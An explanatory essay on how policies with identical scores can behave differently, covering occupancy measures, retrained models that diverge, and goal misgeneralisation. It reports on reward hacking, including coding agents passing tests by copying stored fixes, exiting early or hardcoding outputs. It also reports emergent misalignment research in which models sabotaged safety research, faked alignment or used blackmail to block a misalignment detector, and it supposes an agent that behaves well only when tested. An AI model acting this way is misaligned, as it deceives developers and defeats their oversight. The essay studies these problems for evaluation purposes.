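# Policies with identical scores but different behaviour, and how to tell them apart

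## Policies, runs and scores

In machine learning, a policy is anything that maps situations to actions, such as a program that steers a simulated robot across a floor or a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer. Developers usually compare policies by a score, a single number that sums up performance, such as the average reward or the share of tasks passed, and use it to decide which system to release. Two policies can earn the same score but behave quite differently. Most such differences don't matter, but sometimes one policy has earned its score in a way its developers would reject, or would act badly in situations the test didn't cover, and the developers can't tell this from the score.

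Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

### A simulated agent

Suppose a robot on a five-by-five grid of squares starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a charger in the top-right corner. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, which here is just the robot's square. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *policy* is the rule that picks a move in each square. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state, from stochastic policies, which give each action a in state s a probability, written π(a | s), and draw an action at random according to those probabilities.

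After every move the robot receives a *reward*, which is just a number: say 1 for the move that reaches the charger and 0 for any other. One attempt at the task produces a *run*, the full record of what the policy saw and did, step by step. (Researchers also say trajectory, episode or rollout.) The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, and it is common to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

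R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the charger in eight moves, the fewest possible, earns 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. One that wanders and takes twenty moves earns about 0.14.

If the wheels sometimes slip, the same policy will produce different runs on different attempts. The probability of a particular run is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability π(a | s) that the policy picks that action and the probability that the environment responds as it did. Only the π(a | s) terms depend on the policy; the others are the same for every policy on that floor. The *expected return* is the average of R over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. For realistic systems nobody can compute it exactly, so evaluators average R over many attempts.

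The *success rate* is the share of runs that reach the goal. If a successful run has a total reward of 1 and a failed run has 0, with no discounting, the expected return equals the expected success rate.

Two policies can earn the same score even on this toy floor. The first robot goes up the left wall and then along the top, while the second goes along the bottom and then up the right wall. Without slipping, both take eight moves and earn 0.48, but their paths share only the corners where they start and finish. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) note in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* that returns are the standard measure of a policy's quality for simulated agents, but policies with distinct behaviour can achieve the same returns.

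### A language model with tools

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a *harness*, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and feeds the results back as more text. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a single step in which the model writes some intermediate reasoning and then an action, and the environment carries out the action and returns a new observation.

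Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The agent receives a description of the bug and access to a repository, which contains a project's files and their change history. It might search for a function, read a file, change a few lines, run a test, see the test fail and try again. Eventually it submits a patch, and the evaluators run tests on the patched code.

The terms used for the robot also apply to a language model agent working on a computer, though less exactly. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides actions into plain text, which doesn't change the environment, and structured actions, which query a tool or change the environment. Strictly, the state is the condition of the whole computer, but the model sees only what its commands have printed so far. Researchers therefore usually treat the record of the interaction as the state,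 as *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) does. In that paper, the agent receives a single reward at the end, 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it did not, so expected reward equals expected success rate, as it does for the robot.

The robot's controller and the coding agent are both policies because each takes in a description of the situation and yields an action, or probabilities over actions. Everything else, including runs, returns and success rates, follows from that. An ordinary exchange with a chatbot also fits the definition. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the degenerate case, with one prompt, one response and no further steps. The definition applies whether or not the system understands anything or has goals, so a method for comparing policies need not settle those questions first.

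The policy consists of the model, instructions and harness, so changing any of these can change the behaviour. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 38 models from seven families under one harness. They found that Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better once they split that tool into smaller operations, even though the available functions stayed the same. They therefore describe their scores as results for combinations of model and harness.

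### How developers train such systems

A language model first learns to predict very large amounts of existing text. Developers then train it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses.

In reward-based training, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating a given response. Each attempt receives a reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the actions in high-reward attempts more probable. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, from an AI system's own judgments, or from a program that checks the answer, such as a set of software tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these are proxies that reduce what people want to a much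 simpler quantity, so quite different behaviours receive the same value. For example, a flawed checker can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same reward.

The reward for a coding task often depends only on the outcome. If the tests pass, the simplest training algorithms raise the probability of everything the agent did in that run, so they reinforce a shortcut as much as honest work.

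### Benchmarks and judges

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. Its score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's final patch passes the target tests.

Gupta and colleagues ran each model in their main comparison through this benchmark five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 80.80% (±1.54 percentage points), but they worked differently. Opus 4.6 used the project's existing tests more and more in the second half of a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own throwaway tests for nearly the whole run and used the existing ones only at the end. Gemini also backtracked about three times as much, meaning that its edits moved the code away from a known correct repair after bringing it closer. It is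 hard to see why a developer would object to either habit, so the difference is probably harmless, though it matters for cost and speed.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that solved the same SWE-bench task. One took 10 steps without a failed action, while the other took 49, with repeated failures and recoveries. Each counts as one pass, but the difference is visible in the runs, which record every search, file read, edit, tool call, test and reversal.

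However, runs are long and numerous. Gupta and colleagues collected about 154,000, far more than people can read. Researchers therefore leave much of the reading to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or labels an output or a run. They give the judge a rubric, a written list of what to look for. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra gives each agent's run on a repair task a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 counts as an attempt at undesirable behaviour, such as probing for solution files. A run that scores at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, typically a strategy to pass the checks without making the intended repair. The exploit is successful if the agent also received the award for the task.

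How far to trust such a judge depends on the task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 model responses, two people to each response, for whether the response committed a particular violation, and an LLM judge labelled the same 90. The judge agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% rate at which the humans agreed with one another. But these were responses to single queries, and the judge had a named violation to look for. Noticing something unexpected in the middle of a long coding run is harder, so we shouldn't assume the same agreement rate there.

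### Reward hacking and misalignment

*Reward hacking* means earning the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) defines it for agents as achieving apparent success while failing to accomplish the true underlying task. Wang and colleagues say it occurs when optimization pushes a system toward outputs that do well on the reward developers can measure but worse on the objective they actually have in mind.

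A system is *misaligned* if it pursues something its developers did not intend and would reject if they saw it. Reward hacking is something a system does on a particular occasion. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An agent may stumble on a loophole and use it without having any wider aim that its developers would dislike. Ruling out reward hacking on a benchmark also does not rule out misalignment, since a misaligned agent may solve every test task honestly if the test gives it no occasion to do otherwise or if a good score serves its purposes.

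### Agents A and B

Consider two invented coding agents, A and B, and a benchmark of 100 tasks. Each task presents a software project as it stood just before somebody repaired a bug, and asks the agent for the repair. By an oversight, the project's stored history still contains the later repair. Agent A passes 50 of the 100 tasks and writes all 50 solutions itself. Agent B also passes 50, but it writes only 20 of its solutions and copies the other 30 from the history. (Real agents do this too: Gupta and colleagues caught several at it on a benchmark with the same oversight.)

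Both agents score 50%. If they also pass the same 50 tasks, their lists of passes and failures are identical, and so is every statistic computed from them, including the average, the margin of error and the breakdown by difficulty. Running the benchmark a thousand more times would make the 50% estimate more precise, but it would not distinguish the agents as long as both keep behaving as before.

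Anyone who opens the runs can tell the agents apart in minutes. On one of the 30 tasks, B lists later changes to the project, prints the repair, and then makes an edit that reproduces it line for line. On the same task, A searches for the faulty function, attempts a repair, fails a test and corrects the attempt.

The difference matters when the agents work on new bugs, whose fixes are not in any history. A should still solve about half of the tasks that resemble the benchmark. B could solve anywhere from 20% to 50% of them, because nobody knows how many of the 30 copied repairs it could have written itself.

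It is less clear whether B is misaligned. The copying is reward hacking, because the benchmark was meant to measure skill at repairing bugs. But human programmers routinely consult a project's history, and if nobody told B not to, B may only have taken the task literally. The recorded commands establish what B did, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

B is also an easy case, because it copied during the test and left traces. In a harder case, B writes all 50 solutions itself but would plant a security hole when working for one particular customer, whom no test task mentions. In another, B copies whenever the history is available, except when it believes it is being tested. In either case, its recorded runs could match A's action for action. The question is which methods would reveal a difference between two such agents before release, and which kinds of difference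 they would all miss.

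## What it means for two policies to score the same or behave the same

"The same score" and "the same behaviour" can each mean several things. Two coding agents might have equal averages but fail different tasks. They might also do exactly the same thing on every task in a benchmark and part ways on a task the benchmark lacks. From weakest to strongest, two policies can have:

1. the same average score;
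2. the same result on every task (or the same chance of passing it, if they act partly at random);
3. the same occupancy measure, which means that they visit each state, and take each action there, equally often;
4. the same distribution of runs, so that every possible run is as likely from one as from the other;
5. the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, in every state, including states that neither ever visits;
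6. the same internal workings.

Agreement at any level guarantees agreement at the weaker levels but not at the stronger ones. (For results to follow from occupancy, the state has to include which task the policy is working on, and the reward has to depend only on states and actions.)

### Equal averages

Two policies are *score-equivalent* on a test if their scores agree to within its margin of error. They can still differ a lot. Two agents that each pass 80 of 100 tasks may have only 60 passes in common, since each might pass 20 tasks that the other fails. *HumanSightBench* (2026) scores models separately on visual abilities such as counting and colour perception, and models with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths. A model can also score higher overall but lower on one ability, as GPT-6 Astra did against Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception.

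An average score can also hide how consistent a policy is. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task. Both score 80% on average. If each agent gets five independent tries at every task, the first succeeds all five times on 80 tasks, while the second does so on only about 33 (0.8⁵ of them) on average. But if one success in five is enough, the second agent solves nearly all of the tasks and the first still solves 80. The second agent is preferable when there is a reliable way to check its answers, because it can try again after a failure. Otherwise the first is safer, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

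Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and put them to 18 models repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and solved every group when allowed four tries. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. So models within about two points of each other on a single try were up to twelve points apart on the stricter measure. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary easy questions, because they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong in four tries.

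When a task allows degrees of success, two policies can have the same average reward but different spreads around it. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return* (2024), imagine two robots that cook breakfast. One makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. The other makes a slightly worse breakfast every day, and its average reward is the same. They propose subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average and letting the user choose the multiple, since people differ in how much they mind an occasional bad breakfast. They also point out that a robot might take a different path through the kitchen each day without changing its reward. This could be dangerous for someone used to the usual path, and no statistic computed from rewards would reveal the variation in paths.

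### How often a policy visits each state

Even identical results leave the route open, as with agents A and B in the previous section, one of which copied most of its solutions. The occupancy measure describes what a policy does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for a state s and an action a as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(the policy is in s at step t and takes a) ]

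where E is the average over all possible runs and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each visit counts, but later visits count for less. The factor (1 − γ) makes the numbers add up to 1, so that they form a probability distribution. Apart from the same factor, the expected return is then

J = Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

with the sum running over all states and actions. In words, it is how often the policy does each thing, times the reward for doing it.

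This formula explains why policies with equal returns are common, because fixing the return puts only one linear equation on the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each value of the return cuts a flat slice through it, and policies whose occupancy measures lie on the same slice have the same return. On the five-by-five floor of the previous section, the robot chooses a move in 24 squares, with three free probabilities in each (the fourth follows, because they add up to 1). That makes 72 free numbers, and fixing the return normally removes just one. At the highest possible return the slice is much smaller, but it still contains 70 shortest routes and every mixture of them.

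A smaller floor shows how different two such policies can be. From the start, a robot can go up or down. Either way, it passes through two more states, and its third move takes it to a goal worth 1. With γ = 0.9, both routes have a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, also gives 0.81, because the resulting occupancy measure is a weighted average of those for the two fixed routes.

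The "up" policy and the "down" policy can be identical everywhere except in the start state, because each would carry on to the goal from any of the four states in between. But they spend most of their time in different states. The three steps have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which add up to 2.71, so the "up" policy spends 1/2.71, or 37%, of its weighted time at the start, 33% in the first upper state and 30% in the second. The "down" policy spends the same 37% at the start and the rest in the two lower states. A common measure of how much two distributions differ is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and about 0.63 for these two policies.

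If we count actions as well as states, the distance rises to 1, because the two policies never take the same action in the same state. If the robot stays at the goal forever and we count those steps too, the distance between state visits falls to 0.17. A published distance therefore means little unless we know what was counted. We also can't tell from the distance whether anybody should object to the difference in behaviour, since it would be 0.63 whether the lower corridor was empty or full of people.

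If a policy has no memory, its occupancy measure and the environment together determine how likely each run is, because dividing μ(s, a) by the total occupancy of s gives π(a | s). Policies with memory can have the same occupancy measure but differ in how likely each run is. Suppose a corridor splits and rejoins twice. One robot tosses a coin at each fork, while another tosses a coin at the first fork and repeats its choice at the second. Both go left half the time at each fork, so their occupancy measures agree, but the first robot produces four kinds of run and the second only two. If every left turn carries a penalty of 1, both robots have an average total penalty of 1, but the total is 2 in a quarter of the first robot's runs and half of the second's.

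Language model agents have memory, but when researchers treat the whole record as the state, each state contains its own history and this problem disappears. It returns if an evaluator simplifies the states, as descriptors built from visited states generally do, for instance by counting only how often an agent opens each file.

### Identical runs from different policies

Two policies with exactly the same distribution of runs may still choose different actions in states they never reach. If a robot always goes up the left wall and along the top, and its wheels never slip, no run will show what it would do in the bottom-right corner. Two policies that choose the same action in every state can also compute that action differently. One robot might store a table of 24 moves while another compares its own position with the charger's, so they would behave differently if somebody moved the charger.

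In machine learning, the *Rashomon effect* occurs when models fit the same data equally well but work differently inside. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for this effect in a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, varying only the networks' random starting values.

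Gross and colleagues used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and calculates the exact probabilities. Comparing a few runs would have proved little, because new passengers appear at random places. They found that 82 of the 100 networks always completed the five jobs and behaved identically, with the same states, actions and probabilities.

The researchers estimated how strongly each of the ten inputs influenced a network's choices, and the order varied among the 82 networks. In some, for example, the fuel level had more influence than the taxi's horizontal position, and in others it had less. The researchers then picked five networks with different orders and gave the taxi more jobs. The table shows the probability that each policy completed all of them.

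| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

With seven jobs, one policy always succeeded and two always failed, although no test of their behaviour in the five-job version could have told them apart. The policies also made their mistakes in different states. When Gross and colleagues allowed the taxi any action that at least one of the five would take, the model checker found a way to complete even ten jobs every time. (A simple majority vote among the five did less well. It always succeeded with up to seven jobs and always failed with eight.)

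Gross and colleagues read this as internal differences starting to show in behaviour. I think the experiment supports a weaker claim. The model checker followed only the states that each policy could reach with five jobs, so the policies may already have disagreed in other states, and extra jobs take the taxi into new states. The researchers also did not test a comparison group of policies with matching input rankings, so we can't tell whether the rankings would have helped predict which policies would fail. But the result does show that policies that are exactly equal in one environment may differ after a modest change to it. That should worry anyone who evaluates coding agents, because nobody can check every state such an agent could reach, so the evidence that two of them behave alike is always weaker than it was for these taxis.

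### Comparing actions or comparing visits

In practice two policies rarely agree exactly, so researchers measure how much they differ. One way is to compare the probabilities of their actions in each state and average the difference over the states. Another is to compare their occupancy measures, which can give a very different result.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets the insulin dose after each glucose reading. The training reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so a policy trained on it tends to give slightly less at each reading than a sensible reference policy. The two policies' actions are close, but the small shortfalls add up, and typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

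A small difference in action probabilities can produce a large difference in how often a policy visits each state. Suppose a patient is stable, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of doing something that makes the patient permanently unstable, while a second policy has a 2% chance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the patient spends about 50% of the discounted time in the stable state under the reference policy and about 34% under the second.

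Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that keeping a policy's actions close to a reference policy's does not, in general, ensure that it does as well on the true reward, which measures what the developer wanted. Suppose the developer subtracts from the training reward a penalty for distance from the reference policy's actions. For a very broad class of such penalties, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the reference policy after the penalty but does worse on the true reward.

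Closeness in occupancy does give a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and express each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ training gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy does each thing by how often the reference policy does it, averaging those ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1. The result grows very quickly when the new policy spends time where the reference policy almost never went, and the guarantee no longer holds if the new policy goes somewhere the reference policy never went. But as long as the training gain exceeds the square root, the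 true reward must have risen too.

They then trained policies on flawed rewards in five environments, with different penalties for moving away from a reference policy. In the glucose simulator, the reference policy scored −72.6 on the true reward (in thousands; closer to zero is better). Training on the flawed reward without a penalty lowered this to −599.0. The best penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference policy, while the best penalty on occupancy gave −47.6. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4, so the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. It also did better than the action penalty in simulations of a pandemic, road traffic and a small tomato garden, though only narrowly for traffic.

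The fifth environment was chatbot training, where the two distances are equal. A chatbot that gives one response to one prompt doesn't influence which prompts it receives, so only its response can differ. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distances to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations. This seems right to me if we care about the state of the computer. Two coding agents with very similar probabilities at every step could leave very different files on the disk, because one rare command can delete a directory.

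However, a distance between occupancy measures doesn't show whether a change is for the better. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid worlds, each with a loophole in its reward. For each world they trained three policies: a safe policy that learned in a version without the loophole, a hacking policy that exploited the loophole, and an honest policy that learned from the intended reward. They then took each policy's observed reward, subtracted λ times its occupancy distance from the safe policy, and checked whether any positive λ ranked the honest policy first.

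Often no suitable λ existed. In one game, diamonds are worth 1 per step and rocks −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to +10. No λ worked in any of ten training runs, with either of the two distances or either way of choosing actions. A suitable λ existed in at most 30% of training runs in a tomato-watering game and at most 60% in a box-moving game. The best results came from a game in which the agent can take a forbidden short cut while its supervisor is away. In that game, a suitable λ existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the distance and the way of choosing actions.

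Suppose the safe policy earns 10, the honest policy earns 20 at a distance of 2 from the safe policy, and the hacking policy earns 50 at a distance of 3. The honest policy ranks above the safe one only if λ is less than 5, and above the hacking one only if λ is more than 30. A penalty strong enough to rule out the hacking policy therefore also rules out the honest one, because both are far from the safe policy and the hacking policy earns much more.

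I would not conclude that the approach always fails. Opryshko and colleagues were arguing for a rival method, and they ranked finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues got good results in their own tomato garden with a different reference policy, so success probably depends a lot on how good the reference policy already is. Still, an evaluator who knows only that a new system behaves very differently from a trusted older one can't tell whether it is exploiting a loophole or is more skilled.

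### Policies from the same training method

The same measurements can show how much two policies from the same training method differ. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) train a policy several times with the same algorithm on the same task, changing only the random seed. To measure consistency, they compare the action probabilities of two of the resulting policies in each state and average over the states that policies from this algorithm tend to visit. They compare the probabilities using the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two policies give to an action.

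Ordinary training turns out to be quite inconsistent by this measure. On a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run, three training runs produced three ways of setting off. One cheetah began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. Hussing and colleagues chose this task because policies do well on it, so the differences are not just a matter of some cheetahs having failed to learn. (Why training leaves this much open is the subject of the next section.)

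The proposed remedy makes a policy act more randomly wherever its estimates are unreliable. Many algorithms learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). A higher *temperature* α makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the estimates from two training runs differ by at most Δ in some state. If both runs use the same temperature there, and it is at least Δ/κ for some chosen number κ, then the KL divergence between the two policies in that state is at most 2κ. A training run normally has no access to another run's estimates, so the method trains two estimators within each run and uses their disagreement as a stand-in for Δ.

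Across 18 simulated control tasks with ten training runs each, this reduced the divergence between policies about a hundredfold, with little or no loss of reward at well-chosen settings. Two policies that act almost at random would also count as similar, so Hussing and colleagues checked the actions the policies took over 100 steps and found that these had also become more alike. With one of the two base algorithms, the variation in reward between training runs also fell by up to half.

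More consistent training would make an evaluator's job easier, because a finding about one trained policy would be more likely to hold for the next. The shared behaviour could still be unacceptable, since a method whose policies all exploited the same loophole would count as perfectly consistent. Making the policies as similar as possible also reduced reward by about 5% with the more stable base algorithm and by more than 10% with the other. The trade-off was worse on tasks with more dimensions, such as controlling a simulated body with many joints.

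## Why equal scores can hide different aims

Developers treat a high score as evidence that a system will do what they want once people use it, and often as evidence that it has the right aims. (A system's *aim*, here, is the outcome that best predicts its choices across many situations, including new ones. The word implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.) The inference rests on three premises:

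1. The test measures what the developers want.
2. The situations in the test resemble those in which people will use the system.
3. The system acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

Each version of agent B from the first section breaks one of these premises. The version that copies repairs from a project's history breaks the first, the one that plants a security hole for one customer breaks the second, and the one that copies only when it believes nobody is testing it breaks the third. Experiments with real systems give good reason to doubt the first two premises, while the case against the third is more theoretical.

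### Optimising an imperfect score

A proxy such as a benchmark score can track what developers want quite well at first but stop doing so once training optimizes heavily for that proxy.

Suppose that on each task a coding agent either makes an honest attempt, which passes the tests with probability p, or cheats, which always passes. If it cheats with probability h, its expected score is

J = (1 − h)p + h = p + (1 − p)h

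The score rises with h, so the highest-scoring policy always cheats. With p = 0.5, an agent that never cheats scores 50% and repairs half the bugs, while one that always cheats scores 100% and repairs none.

Training usually gets there gradually. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the probability of cheating, through h = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected score:

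dJ/dθ = (1 − p) × h(1 − h)

The push towards cheating is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent can rarely solve honestly. It is very weak while cheating is rare. At h = 0.01 it is about a sixteenth of what it is at h = 0.2, and a policy that never tries the shortcut gets no push towards it. So two training runs that differ only by luck can produce an honest policy and a cheating one.

Careful design of the proxy is not enough to rule out reward hacking. Two rewards are *unhackable* if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a theorem that, when policies may randomise freely, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The formula for expected return in the previous section shows why. The return is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, so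 each reward has a direction in which it increases fastest. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a change, and unhackable pairs do exist when developers choose from a finite set of policies.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

An agent that cheats on coding tests need not be misaligned in any wider sense. Anthropic examined whether such cheating leads to wider misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the study followed models from their initial training on text through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in environments from Anthropic's production training.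 Some models discovered ways to cheat and then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to share the developers' aims. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect. Honest solutions fail such tests, so p in the formula above is close to 0. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions hinted at both tricks, as Anthropic's had. After 24 training steps, the runs that learned to hack were hacking nearly 100% of the time.

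The researchers then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which an auditor agent probed the model and an LLM judge graded the transcripts. The other two came from simulated office work, where the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misalignment, or, in a separate scenario, frame a colleague for a compliance violation, which would expand its own role. The five runs that learned to hack ended with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Misalignment rose as these runs learned to hack, and it did not rise this way in runs that never learned to.

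Another group of models was trained with an extra instruction that described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. These models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never hacked. Two models can therefore exploit the same loopholes for the same reward and still behave very differently elsewhere, and neither their reward nor a list of their hacks would distinguish them.

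It is unclear how general this is. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested, so the remedy may depend on the model or the training. The replication also used hints and impossible tests, which make hacking much more likely than usual, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the effect. Low misalignment scores after a remedy are not conclusive, because common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

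### Retrained models that tie and then diverge

Even a test that measures the right thing covers only some situations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data.

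One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. In the early stages, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the standard equations predict that at the peak about 30% of the population will be infected at once in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. Both models fit the early data equally well, so those data provide no basis for choosing between them.

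D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

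The tie on ordinary photographs also concealed a good deal of disagreement. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of them. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, two copies disagreed about 51% of the images. (ObjectNet shares only some of ImageNet's categories, and on ordinary photographs from those categories the figure was 24.5%.)

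A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, did better on average but had the same problem. Its 30 versions averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, which rose to 1.9 points when the researchers altered the contrast.

These models are now old, and even the best copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, so we can learn little from the figures about how current systems fail. But the weaknesses varied with the random seed, so an equal score is not enough reason to assume that an audit still applies after the system is retrained.

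Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately produced such alternatives. They trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same input features. On questions about photographs, this produced three models that agreed on most of the training and validation questions but relied on different visual clues. They conclude that, without further assumptions, evaluators can't tell from held-out accuracy which model will perform best under new conditions.

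### Goal misgeneralisation

The image classifiers made mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. An agent can also remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong outcome, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts this with goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the developers intended. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective is correct.

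The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

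The raw success rate can be misleading here, because an agent that just runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may reflect only greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Move right" is only one description that fits the agent's behaviour. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the agent's *critic*, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, and ordinary training levels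 could not have distinguished either one from the intended goal.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to separate.

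*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety standard training needs to teach the intended goal. In one of its three games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" usually works as well as "go to the cheese". The mouse learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, but only about 1% in one where the cheese usually sits on a dish.

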